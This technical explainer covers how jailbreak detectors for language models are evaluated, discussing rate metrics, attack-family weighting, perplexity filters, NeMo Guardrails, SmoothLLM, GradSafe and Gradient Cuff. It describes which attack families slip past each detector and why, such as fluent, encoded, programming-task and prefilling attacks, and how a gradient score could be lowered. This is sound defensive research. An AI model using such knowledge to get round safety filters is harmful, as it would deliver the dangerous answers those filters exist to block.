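# Worst-case robustness reporting for jailbreak detectors

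## What does a jailbreak detector's average score measure?

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, written to make a model give the kind of harmful answer its developers trained it to refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), written for the industry consortium MLCommons, reports tests of eight openly available models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with eleven known jailbreak methods. Averaged over the models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack. The results varied widely between models, however, with the share rising by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models and falling for three of the larger ones.

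Maple and colleagues classify the harm a request aims at separately from the method that gets the request past the model's training. An attack, in this sense, is one method of turning a harmful request into a jailbreak, whatever the request is, and attacks that work alike form an attack family. The main families are hand-written prompts, which people write and share online; optimised suffixes, which a search program builds and appends to the request; model-written prompts, which a second language model drafts and revises; disguised requests, whose wording hides what the user wants; foreign-language requests, often in languages where the model's safety training is weak; and multi-turn attacks, which spread the request over a conversation.

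Anyone who averages over attack families must first decide what counts as a family, and the boundaries are a matter of convention. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts translation as a form of disguise. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts attacks that exploit a model's ability to call functions in their own class. Maple and colleagues sort single-turn attacks alone into seventeen mechanisms.

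A jailbreak detector is a mechanism outside the model's own training that labels a prompt, a conversation or a response as an attack or as harmless. Much of the literature calls this a "guardrail" or "filter". A detector on the prompt can stop it before the model starts computing an answer. A detector inside the model uses the numbers the model computes while processing the prompt, so only someone with access to the model's internals can run it. A detector on the response has to wait for the answer, but it judges the text that would do the harm. Operators can also combine positions, as in the pipeline that Xin and colleagues study, which has one filter before the model and another after it.

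### Thresholds, hits and false alarms

Most detectors give each input a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the detector flags the input. Testers then run the detector on inputs they already know to be jailbreaks or harmless, and count how many of each kind it flags. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack inputs | 150 | 50 | 200 | Detection rate: 75% |
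| Harmless inputs | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | False positive rate: 2% |

The detection rate is the share of attack inputs that the detector flags. Some papers print its complement, the pass rate, which is 25% here. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. Both rates depend on the same threshold, and lowering it can raise both but never reduces either, so a detection rate on its own means very little. Xin and colleagues ran several detectors on 417 harmful requests in plain form and 417 harmless requests on matching topics. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, flagged 100% of the harmful requests and 100% of the harmless ones. LlamaGuard, another Meta classifier, flagged 96% of the harmful requests and 6% of the harmless ones. Maple and colleagues make the same point about whole systems, writing that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe".

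A detector's setup can matter as much as the choice of detector. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) placed Llama Guard around 33 models and had a judge model score how fully the models answered 1,120 ordinary questions. The mean score fell from 8.62 out of 10 to 1.10. They warn that their thresholds and implementation may account for the drop, which is probably right given the 6% that Xin and colleagues measured on much more sensitive questions.

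Operators usually set a detector's threshold to meet a false positive budget, such as 5% or 1%. They score a collection of harmless prompts and choose the threshold that only that share of the prompts exceeds. The budget holds for similar prompts but may not hold for others. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used 200 curated instructions to set a 5% threshold for MTK, a detector that reads a model's internal states. When they tested it on harmless prompts from real users, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of them, depending on the model it was monitoring.

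Neither rate depends on how rare attacks are, but *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) notes that the risk in deployment does. Suppose one message in a thousand is an attack. At the rates in the table, a detector that checks a million messages flags 750 attacks and, with a false positive rate of 2%, nearly 20,000 harmless messages. Somebody has to review those flags, which is the practical reason for false positive budgets of 1% or less.

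Since every threshold yields a different pair of rates, many papers report the AUC, which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC measures how well the detector ranks inputs, and a detector can rank them well and still flag no attacks. Suppose every instance of an attack scores higher than 92 of 100 harmless inputs and lower than the other eight. The AUC is 0.92, but if the threshold is set so that only five of the 100 harmless inputs exceed it, every attack scores below the threshold and the detector flags none of them.

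Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK can have a high AUC for an attack and still miss almost all of it. On Llama-3-8B, an open-weight chat model from Meta, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for one optimised-suffix attack but detected only 0.2% of it at a 5% false positive budget. On the older Llama-2, the detection rate for the same attack rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate moved from 5.4% to 7.6%. The attack's scores lay in a narrow band beside the threshold, so a small shift in the threshold moved most of them across it. The gap between AUC and detection rate remains after averaging over attacks. Across all twelve attack families, MTK's mean AUC on Llama-3 was 0.962, but its mean detection rate was 74.2% at the 5% budget and 17.4% at the 1% budget.

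### What happens to the prompts that get through

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get past the detector and draw a harmful answer from the model. It depends on both the detector and the model, so it can be higher or lower than one would expect from the detection rate alone.

*HE-Guardrail* (2026), a study of detectors that run on encrypted text, reports results for GradSafe and JBShield. GradSafe, which uses the model's loss gradients, stopped 37.7% of attack inputs on average over six attacks, but the attack success rate was 10.8% with GradSafe and 11.0% with no detector. JBShield, which uses the model's internal states, stopped 23% of attack inputs and left the success rate unchanged on all six attacks. It seems that the model would have refused nearly all the inputs these detectors stopped.

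The same blind spot can also do more harm with one model than with another. Xin and colleagues tested a disguised attack and found that GradSafe flagged only 15% of the prompts, whether the target was the open model Qwen2.5-7B or Vicuna-7B. Without a detector, Qwen gave a harmful answer to none of these prompts and Vicuna to 62%. An operator who replaces Qwen with Vicuna therefore turns a harmless gap into a serious one without changing the detector.

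The prompts a detector misses may still work against the model. Biswas tested this for prompt injection, a related attack that plants instructions in documents the model reads, and found that the injections detectors missed worked on live models about as often as the ones they caught. This may not carry over to jailbreaks, but it shows that someone has to run the missed attacks against a model to find out how much the misses matter.

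Attack success is hard to measure because someone must decide whether each answer was harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six commonly used automated judges that define success differently. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 answers that one well-known judge had marked as harmful and found that three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. They therefore treat their detection rates as a measure of attack prompts caught and make no claim about harm prevented. A good reason to report the detection rate is that it doesn't require judging answers, though readers may mistake it for a measure of harm prevented.

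### Who sets the weights

An average detection rate combines the rates for several attacks. Write *d*₁ for the detection rate on the first attack and *w*₁ for the weight of that attack in the average, and so on up to the *n*th attack. Then

average = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ, where the weights add up to 1.

At a given threshold, the rates *d* describe how the detector performs on each attack. The weights *w* describe the test, and whoever assembled the test chose them. Suppose a detector catches every instance of attack A and no instance of attack B. With the same threshold, it scores 90% on a test where A makes up nine tenths of the instances and B the rest, but 10% on a test where A makes up only one tenth.

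Counting every attack equally, however many prompts it has, is also a choice about weighting. Wang and colleagues, for instance, give an attack with 100 prompts the same weight as one with 1,000. Tehabsim and colleagues also weight their twelve families equally, although the families range from 19 to 500 prompts. This gives MTK an average of 57.0% on Llama-2, whereas weighting by prompt would give about 51%. Three of the twelve families use the same method of persuasive rewording, with three different language models doing the rewording, so that method gets a quarter of the total weight.

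The Llama-3 results show how much the choice of attacks can change the average. The 74.2% average includes the suffix attack that MTK almost never detected. A tester with a slightly different collection might have left that attack out in good faith, and the average would have been about 81%. If the attack had made up half of the test, the average would have been about 41%.

Attack success rates have the same weakness, and the large differences in strength between attacks add to it. Reš and colleagues scored undefended models from 0 to 10 on how fully they complied with 22 attacks. The median score was 4 or less for the weakest attacks and 10 for the strongest. Almost any defence will look good on a test with many weak attacks, and they conclude that aggregate success rates "conflate defense quality with benchmark composition". Their remedy is to report the results for each attack separately.

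### Stable traffic and attackers who choose

An average detection rate is still the right figure for planning if the operator knows the mix of attacks in its traffic, the mix stays stable, and the average is weighted by that mix. With 10,000 attack attempts a month and an average detection rate of 90%, about 1,000 attempts get through, however the misses are spread across attack types. A known, stable mix is plausible where most attackers paste in prompts that already circulate and don't know what detector they face. Tehabsim and colleagues and Reš and colleagues both explicitly restrict their experiments to roughly this kind of attacker.

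The condition fails once attackers respond to whether their attempts succeed. They shift towards attacks that get through, so the weights come to depend on the detection rates and the old average no longer describes current traffic. Suppose that, for the earlier detector that always catches A and never catches B, B is at first a tenth of all attempts. The 90% average is accurate in the first month. But everyone who tried A and failed has a reason to try something else, and once they have all switched to B, the detector catches nothing, even though rerunning the original test would still give 90%.

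A carefully weighted average is useful for forecasting the volume of ordinary misuse. Much of that misuse probably comes from attackers who don't try every attack, since many give up after a refusal, some attacks take skill or computing power, and the drift towards B could be slow. But where even one harmful answer is too many, the operator has to worry about the most persistent attacker, who needs only one attack that works. The relevant figure is then the detector's lowest detection rate on any attack, which the average does not reveal. An average of 90% over ten attacks can come from 90% on each of them, or from 100% on nine and 0% on the tenth.

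## Why do rule-based detectors catch one kind of attack and miss others?

The simplest jailbreak detectors look for one property that a developer has noticed in a known attack. The developer describes the property as a pattern, or measures it and picks a cut-off by hand, and the detector flags every input that matches. Keyword lists, perplexity filters and perturbation checks such as SmoothLLM all work this way, though taxonomies classify them differently. Wang and colleagues count SmoothLLM as rule-based because it checks a model's answers for keywords, but they class perplexity filters as model-based because these rely on a statistical property of the text. For worst-case detection, the label matters less than the design, because an attack that lacks the chosen property gets through, however harmful the request.

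Keyword lists flag any text that contains a listed word or phrase, and regular expressions do the same for patterns, such as any string shaped like a phone number. These rules work well against prompts copied unchanged from a website. But they match the characters in a prompt, not the request it makes. A translated request may contain nothing on the list, while a journalist who quotes a known jailbreak to ask about it triggers a flag. Adding entries to the list raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate, as lowering a threshold does.

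### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model processes the text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × [log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁ … *x*ₙ₋₁)] ).

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In an invented example, the four tokens of a sentence have probabilities 1/10, 1/20, 1/5 and 1/10. Their product is 1/10,000, the fourth root of that is 1/10, and the perplexity is 10. If a meaningless fragment with a probability of 1/100,000 replaces the last token, the perplexity rises to 100.

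*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports perplexities from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 136.60, "This film is bad" has 237.38, and "This film is goodd" has 1,044.97. The typo raises the perplexity more than sevenfold without changing the meaning, while reversing the meaning less than doubles it. Perplexity measures how usual the wording is and barely reflects what the words ask for.

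A perplexity filter can catch attacks whose text is hard to predict. The program that builds an optimised suffix picks tokens for their effect on the target model. Unless its designer adds a penalty for odd text, the suffix is usually a run of very unlikely tokens. A role-play prompt is ordinary prose, so most of its tokens are fairly likely given the ones before. A long prompt can have even lower perplexity because the earlier text makes the later text easier to predict.

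Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a perplexity filter on GCG, the best-known suffix attack. The filter flagged every prompt the attack produced. But it let through every request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English, because it is designed to detect strange text and those requests contain none.

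A filter that scores the whole prompt can miss a suffix inside a long message. Suppose 200 tokens of normal prose have a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 5,000. Averaging the logarithms gives the whole prompt a perplexity of about 33, which looks normal. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which scores each stretch of text separately. The window helped most against an adaptive attacker. Suffixes built to have low perplexity almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one.

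*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text. It warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so harmless messages that contain them may trigger the filter.

### The default threshold in NeMo Guardrails

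NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's software library for adding filters to language-model applications. One of its filters uses GPT-2 Large to compute the perplexity of the beginning and the end of any input longer than 20 words, and flags the input if either value exceeds 1,845.65. The minimum length is probably sensible, because one typo can greatly change the perplexity of a four-word sentence.

According to NVIDIA's documentation page *Jailbreak Protection*, the developers generated 50 prompts with GCG and used the second-lowest perplexity among them as the threshold. They report that this setting detects 49 of the 50. Only one prompt lies below the second-lowest value, so the result would have been 49 whatever the perplexities were, counting the prompt on the threshold as caught. The 49 of 50 therefore follows from how NVIDIA chose the threshold and doesn't show how the filter performs on new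 prompts.

A better estimate of the expected detection rate for new GCG prompts is about 96%. A 51st prompt from the same attack with the same settings is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 51, so its chance of falling below the second-lowest of the first 50 is 2/51, or about 4%. With only 50 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 91%. This is still a very good result, and the circular test has inflated it only slightly. The larger problem is that the estimate can't be extended to other attack families, because none of their prompts were used to set the threshold.

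NVIDIA reports a false positive rate of 0.04%, measured on harmless prompts from three datasets of requests and jailbreaks, plus 1,000 general instructions. The filter is meant only for English, and the page warns of "significantly more false positives on non-English text, including code". An operator whose users write in Turkish or paste in Python therefore needs to measure the rate again and probably raise the threshold, which would let more suffixes through. The threshold also applies only to GPT-2 Large, since a different scoring model would assign different perplexities to the same prompts.

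A second rule in the same library works in the opposite direction, flagging long, fluent text. It divides the input's length by its perplexity and flags high values. The default threshold is the average ratio among a set of known jailbreaks. At that threshold, the rule caught 31.19% of the jailbreaks and flagged 7.44% of the harmless prompts. The highest ratio in the data belonged to a harmless prompt, so even a very strict threshold would not separate the two groups cleanly. Long, fluent text is common in jailbreaks, but also in careful instructions and pasted documents.

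Both rules also depend on the detector being available. If it crashes or times out, NeMo Guardrails logs the failure and lets the request through without returning an error, so the detection rate during an outage is zero for every attack.

### SmoothLLM and fragile suffixes

A perturbation check tests how easily changes to a prompt stop it from working. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that optimised suffixes are fragile. Randomly changing a tenth of a suffix's characters could cut its attack success rate to below 1%.

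1. Make *N* copies of the prompt and randomly change *q* per cent of the characters in each copy.
2. Send every copy to the model and collect the *N* answers.
3. Judge whether each answer is a jailbreak.
4. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, return one of them; otherwise return one of the others.

SmoothLLM is strictly a defence rather than a detector, but when most of its copies of an attack prompt draw refusals, it returns a refusal, which comparative studies in effect count as a detection.

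The mathematical guarantee depends on an assumption that Robey and colleagues call *k*-instability. A suffix is *k*-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least *k* of the suffix's characters change and succeeds whenever fewer do. In their Llama 2 experiments, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. With *q* at 10%, each copy has 16 changed characters, about nine of them in the suffix. An attack that fails after five changes would therefore fail in nearly every copy.

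Write α for the probability that a single altered copy no longer jailbreaks the model. For an even *N*, the vote stops the attack with probability

Σ C(*N*, *t*) × α*ᵗ* × (1 − α)*ᴺ⁻ᵗ*, summed over *t* from *N*/2 to *N*,

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. If α is 0.8, ten copies raise the chance of stopping the attack from 80% to 99.4%. If α is 0.4, they lower it from 40% to 37%. Voting makes a reliable effect more reliable, but it can't rescue a perturbation that usually leaves the attack working.

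α is high for optimised suffixes. Without a defence, GCG succeeded in 98% of cases against Vicuna and in about half against Llama 2. SmoothLLM with more than six copies reduced both rates to below 1%. The assumption is still stricter than the evidence supports, because real suffixes have no exact number of changes at which they always fail. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) therefore replaces it with a probabilistic version.

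Fluent prompts give less reason to expect a high α. People, and often language models, can still read a role-play prompt with scattered typos, and the attack doesn't depend on any single character. Against PAIR, one of the model-written attacks, SmoothLLM did better than this reasoning suggests. It halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Perhaps many of these prompts barely work, so a small change is enough to make the model refuse. But the *k*-instability argument doesn't cover such cases, and an operator can't know how well a new fluent attack will work without testing it.

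The judge in the third step has the same problems as keyword rules. When *q* was large, the models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and Robey and colleagues note that several common judges count this reply as a jailbreak. More perturbation could therefore raise the measured attack success rate.

SmoothLLM can give ordinary users worse answers without flagging any harmless prompts, because the model answers garbled versions of their questions. The false positive rate doesn't measure this harm. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, SmoothLLM with *q* at 5% and 20 copies reduced Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%.

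### One filter, many different scores

The best evidence on how unevenly these rules perform comes from *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which uses perplexity and SmoothLLM as baselines for its own detector. The paper gives separate results for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The table shows AUCs, and the mean over the 28 hand-written attacks was calculated from the paper's averages for two subgroups.

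| Attack | Perplexity, 7B | Perplexity, 13B | SmoothLLM, 7B | SmoothLLM, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes (GCG) | 0.972 | 0.963 | 0.942 | 0.980 |
| Optimised but readable prompts (AutoDAN) | 0.817 | 0.702 | 0.820 | 0.836 |
| Model-written prompts (PAIR) | 0.272 | 0.114 | 0.863 | 0.924 |
| Enciphered requests (Cipher) | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.503 | 0.910 |
| Hand-written attacks, lowest of 28 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.505 | 0.512 |
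| Hand-written attacks, mean of 28 | 0.614 | 0.608 | 0.714 | 0.740 |
| Hand-written attacks, highest of 28 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.973 |

An AUC near zero is much worse than chance. On the 7B model, a random Cipher prompt had higher perplexity than a random harmless prompt less than 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the attack's fixed format and worked examples, which make the text predictable. Harmless prompts can have fairly high perplexity, so the filter tends to rank them as more suspicious than these attacks. Reversing the rule would catch these attacks but miss the suffixes it was written to detect.

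Almost none of the hand-written attacks had a perplexity AUC near the group's mean. On the 7B model, the AUC was above 0.9 for thirteen of the 28 attacks and below 0.5 for nine, and only three fell between 0.5 and 0.8. The same nine were below 0.5 on the 13B model, which is expected because perplexity depends on the prompt and the scoring model, and hand-written prompts don't change with the target.

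Because SmoothLLM gives a yes-or-no result and Chen and colleagues assume that its false positive rate is zero, its AUC is one half plus half its detection rate. The lowest possible AUC is therefore 0.5, which means that it catches nothing. SmoothLLM stopped 1% of Cipher prompts on the 7B Llama 2 model and 82% on the 13B model. It relies on the target model's answers, so its result on one model is weak evidence about its result on the other.

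In the same experiments, the perplexity filter flagged 6.2% of harmless prompts at a threshold that caught 97.6% of GCG prompts on Llama-2-7B. That is about 150 times NVIDIA's false positive rate of 0.04%, at nearly the same detection rate. The two results don't contradict each other, because the filters score different parts of the prompt and the harmless prompts come from different collections. But the comparison does show that NVIDIA's figure is a poor guide to the rate an operator would see on different traffic.

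### The case for keeping them

A rule written for one attack can still easily beat a more general method on that attack. On GCG prompts aimed at Vicuna-7B, perplexity had an AUC of 0.986, compared with 0.725 for Chen and colleagues' newer detector. Such a rule also needs few or no labelled examples, and when it flags a harmless message, the operator can see which phrase or number was responsible and correct it.

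Perplexity also takes little time to compute. In Chen and colleagues' timing test on Llama 2, a batch of harmless prompts took 394 seconds without a detector, 412 with a perplexity filter and 1,568 with SmoothLLM. The delay depends on the hardware, though. NVIDIA measured an average delay of 115 milliseconds per prompt for its heuristics on a graphics processor and about two seconds on an ordinary processor.

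Robey and colleagues defend SmoothLLM's extra queries by comparing them with the number an attacker needs. GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix, whereas SmoothLLM typically needs at most 20 to check a prompt. This is a fair comparison for a single prompt, but the operator has to check every message, including the harmless ones. At ten queries per message, checking 25,600 messages takes as many queries as producing the suffix, which the attacker may be able to reuse.

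More rules can close other known gaps. *Broken-Token* (2025), for example, proposes counting characters per token to find obfuscated prompts, which works because tokenisers break unusual strings into many short pieces. Each such rule may flag few harmless messages, but the false positives accumulate. Ten rules that each flag 0.5% of harmless messages may together flag as many as 5%. And a fluent prompt in plain English can have normal perplexity, a normal number of characters per token and no listed keyword, so it may pass all of these rules.

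## Why do gradient-signature detectors fail on particular attacks?

Gradient-based detectors measure how the protected model reacts to a prompt, rather than examining the prompt's wording. They do this by computing the gradient of the loss, a calculation also used in training. The loss is a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the text it should have produced. The gradient lists, for each of the model's parameters (the billions of adjustable numbers that make up the model), how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A detector computes the gradient without using it to adjust the parameters, as training would.

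A gradient signature is a pattern in the gradients that the detectors' designers say unsafe prompts share, regardless of topic or wording. If every attack had this signature, a detector with one stored pattern could catch them all, including attacks not yet invented.

### How GradSafe scores a prompt

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known detector of this kind. It pairs each prompt with the one-word reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss on that reply. A model trained to refuse gives "Sure" a low probability after a harmful request. Xie and colleagues conjecture that raising this probability would mean undoing the model's safety training, whereas after a harmless request there is no refusal to undo. If so, harmful requests on quite different topics should produce similar gradients on the parameters involved.

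GradSafe needs only four reference prompts. The two harmful ones are a request for fake news about China and a role-play instruction that ends by asking for a pornographic story. The two harmless ones ask for a cake recipe and a story about pets.

1. Pair each reference prompt with "Sure" and compute the gradient.
2. Cut every matrix of gradient values into its rows and columns. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this gives 2,498,560 slices.
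3. For each slice, average the gradients of the two harmful prompts and store the result as the unsafe reference.
4. Compare all four prompts with the reference by cosine similarity. Keep the slice if the mean similarity of the harmful prompts exceeds that of the harmless ones by more than 1.
5. For a new prompt, compute the gradient in the same way and average its similarity to the reference over all the slices kept.
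6. Flag the prompt if the average exceeds 0.25.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The score of a prompt *x* is

score(*x*) = (1/*m*) × Σ cos(*g*ₖ(*x*), *r*ₖ), summed over the *m* slices kept,

where *r*ₖ is the unsafe reference for slice *k*, and *g*ₖ(*x*) is slice *k* of the gradient of −log *p*("Sure" | *x*).

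The fourth step keeps about 200,000 slices, which Xie and colleagues call safety-critical parameters. Because no cosine exceeds 1, a gap of more than 1 means the harmless prompts had a negative mean similarity to the reference. The requirement on the two harmful prompts is weaker than it looks, since each supplies half of the reference. If their gradients on a slice are equal in length and at right angles, each still has a similarity of 0.71 to their average, so the slice can pass even though the gradients have no direction in common.

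With so few references, the results depend on which harmful prompts are chosen. Xie and colleagues drew random pairs from a pool of ten harmful prompts and tested the detector with each pair on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts. The area under the precision-recall curve, a summary score with a maximum of 1, averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.042. With five harmful references instead of two, the mean rose to 0.928 and the standard deviation fell to 0.022. Changing the harmless references made almost no difference.

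Two further experiments support the conjecture about safety training. On a version of Llama 2 without that training, the XSTest score fell from 0.936 to 0.574, not far above the 0.44 expected from random guessing. Replacing the paired reply "Sure" with "I'm sorry" lowered the original score only to 0.914, but replacing it with the neutral word "I" lowered it to 0.687. The signature seems to come from training the model to refuse, and it shows up clearly only when the paired reply amounts to accepting or refusing the request.

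In the original tests, GradSafe did better than Llama Guard without any training of its own. It caught 95% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, compared with 83% for Llama Guard, and GradSafe's precision there implies a false positive rate of about 13%. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, GradSafe caught 67% and Llama Guard 40%. But Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably. XSTest has short, simple prompts, and although ToxicChat includes some jailbreaks, the paper doesn't report results for those separately or give a detection rate for any single attack.

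### Gradient Cuff and fragile attacks

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, use a gradient without storing any reference. Their detector samples *N* answers to the prompt from the protected model and counts the refusals, which it recognises by phrases such as "I cannot". The refusal loss is the share of answers that are not refusals:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − (number of refusals)/*N*.

If *f*(*x*) is below 0.5, the model mostly refuses, and Gradient Cuff flags the prompt at once. Otherwise it makes small random changes to the prompt's embedding, the numbers that represent its words inside the model, and measures how much the refusal loss moves. With *P* random directions *u*₁ to *u*ₚ and a step size μ, the estimated gradient is

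*g*(*x*) = Σ [ (*f*(*x* + μ*u*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*)) / μ ] × *u*ᵢ, summed over *i* from 1 to *P*.

Gradient Cuff flags the prompt if the length of *g*(*x*) exceeds a threshold, which the operator sets using harmless prompts to keep the false positive rate within a chosen limit. Hu and colleagues sampled ten answers for the original prompt and ten more after shifting it in each of ten directions, so checking one prompt can require 110 answers.

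GradSafe uses only the direction of a gradient over the model's parameters, while Gradient Cuff uses only the length of a gradient over the prompt. Gradient Cuff therefore depends on whether the model's compliance is fragile, not on whether a new attack resembles an old one. Hu and colleagues found that the refusal loss changes more steeply around malicious prompts than around harmless ones, which makes sense if a small disturbance is often enough to restore the refusal.

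Gradient Cuff must miss any attack that makes the model comply in every sample, with and without the random changes. In that case *f* is always 1, so every difference in the formula is zero, and so is the estimated gradient. No useful threshold can separate such a prompt from a harmless one. SmoothLLM, the perturbation check described earlier, has the same weakness, and its detection rates vary across attacks in roughly the same way. On Vicuna-7B, both methods had their lowest detection rates on the optimised but readable AutoDAN prompts (49% for Gradient Cuff and 0% for SmoothLLM) and their highest on requests encoded in Base64 (100% and 91%).

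A small change in threshold had a large effect on the weakest result. In a second comparison by Hu and colleagues, a slightly higher threshold lowered the false positive rate from 3.4% to 2.6%. The average detection rate over six attacks fell from 74% to 67%, while the rate for AutoDAN fell from 49% to 24%. These figures somewhat overstate the detector's performance, because Hu and colleagues also count prompts that got past Gradient Cuff but that the model then refused.

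### GradSafe on nine attacks

Xin and colleagues report per-attack results, which the GradSafe paper lacks. They drew 417 harmful requests from five existing benchmarks, leaving out any that overlapped in meaning. GradSafe worked well on the plain requests, flagging 97% of the harmful ones and 12% of their harmless counterparts. Xin and colleagues then ran it on jailbreak versions of the harmful requests, and the table shows the detection rates for nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B.

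| Attack | Form of the prompt | GradSafe detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | Request with a readable, model-written suffix | 97% |
| TAP | Request revised by a second model | 78% |
| PAIR | Request revised by a second model | 75% |
| DeepInception | Nested fiction | 15% |
| AutoDAN | Optimised but readable prompt | 8% |
| DrAttack | Request split into parts | 8% |
| ReNeLLM | Reworded request inside another task | 3% |
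| CodeChameleon | Programming task | 0% |
| Adaptive Attack | Template with an optimised suffix | 0% |

GradSafe's detection rate varies just as widely for Llama-2-7B, from 96% on AdvPrompter to 0% on CodeChameleon. It caught no CodeChameleon prompts for any of the seven target models.

According to Xin and colleagues, GradSafe depends heavily on seeing a meaningful question followed by an answer that starts with "Sure". The order of the table largely fits this explanation. AdvPrompter leaves the harmful request readable at the start of the prompt, and GradSafe catches nearly all of it. A programming task, by contrast, contains no plain question, and a completed program would not naturally begin with "Sure". The reference prompts may add to the problem, since both harmful ones end in a direct instruction in ordinary English.

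This explanation doesn't cover every result. GradSafe caught 3% of the ReNeLLM prompts aimed at Llama-3.1 but 98% of those aimed at Qwen2.5-7B. Xin and colleagues took the gradients from a Llama-2 model for every target, at the same threshold of 0.25, so the detector was identical in both cases and only the prompts differed, though they came from the same attack. Some of the figures also look unreliable. For PAIR on Llama-3.1, the published shares of flagged and passed prompts add up to 109%. The AutoDAN and DrAttack results for that model are identical for Llama Guard and PromptGuard as well as GradSafe, which suggests a copying error. The zeros for CodeChameleon recur for all seven targets, so they are much stronger evidence than any single entry.

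*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) proposes a different cause. It argues that prefilling attacks, which supply the opening words of the model's answer, make "Sure" a natural continuation and so suppress the part of the gradient that reflects the model's resistance. In the paper's tests, GradSafe caught 0% of prefilling attacks on a Qwen model, 2% of AutoDAN prompts on a Mistral model, and 17.7% and 36.7% of GCG suffix prompts on the same two models.

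Cosine similarity ignores length, so shrinking the whole gradient evenly doesn't change its score. To lower the score, an attack has to shrink the part that points along the unsafe reference more than the rest. Suppose that, on one slice, a harmful prompt's gradient has a component of 3 along the reference and a component of 4 at right angles to it, which gives a similarity of 0.6. Halving both components leaves the similarity at 0.6, but reducing the first to 1 and leaving the second at 4 lowers it to 0.24, just below the threshold.

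If this account is right, better reference prompts may not fix GradSafe's problem. A successful jailbreak stops the model from refusing, so the gradient may contain little sign of refusal to detect. Some of the signature could remain, since a model could still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. But the detector isn't independent of the model's safety training, so an attack that defeats the training may also weaken the signature.

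The two explanations are compatible, and each fits some attacks better than others. GCG leaves the original request in plain words, so the format of the question can't explain why GradSafe misses the attack. The resistance explanation applies less directly to Xin and colleagues' results, because an attack tuned to make Llama-3.1 comply need not make "Sure" a more natural reply for the Llama-2 model that supplied the gradients. To separate the explanations, researchers could replace "Sure" with an opening suited to each attack's format and see whether the detection rate recovers.

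Detection is similarly uneven on models that also accept images. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports that on LLaVA, an open vision-language model, GradSafe's AUC was 0.91 on one collection of attacks but 0.68 on FigStep, which places the text of the request in an image.

Computing gradients is also slow. Xin and colleagues report that GradSafe took about 1,450 times as long per sample as Llama Guard.

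### Synthetic and real harmless conversations

The tests above measure how GradSafe handles attacks, but it can also fail if its threshold doesn't suit harmless traffic. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, applied GradSafe to whole conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. They discarded the model's replies, moved a window over the user's messages, scored the text in each window, and gave the conversation its highest window score. For comparison, they joined all the user's messages and scored them once.

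Sheta and colleagues compared 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks with two sets of harmless conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote the first set, 183 polished conversations about subjects such as cooking and travel. The second was 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, sampled to match the lengths of the attacks. They chose the threshold on the synthetic set and then applied it to WildChat.

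| | Synthetic conversations | WildChat conversations |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, windows of three messages | 0.984 | 0.761 |
| AUC, all messages at once | 0.978 | 0.738 |
| False positive rate, windows of three messages | 8.74% | 90.85% |
| False positive rate, all messages at once | 15.30% | 90.65% |

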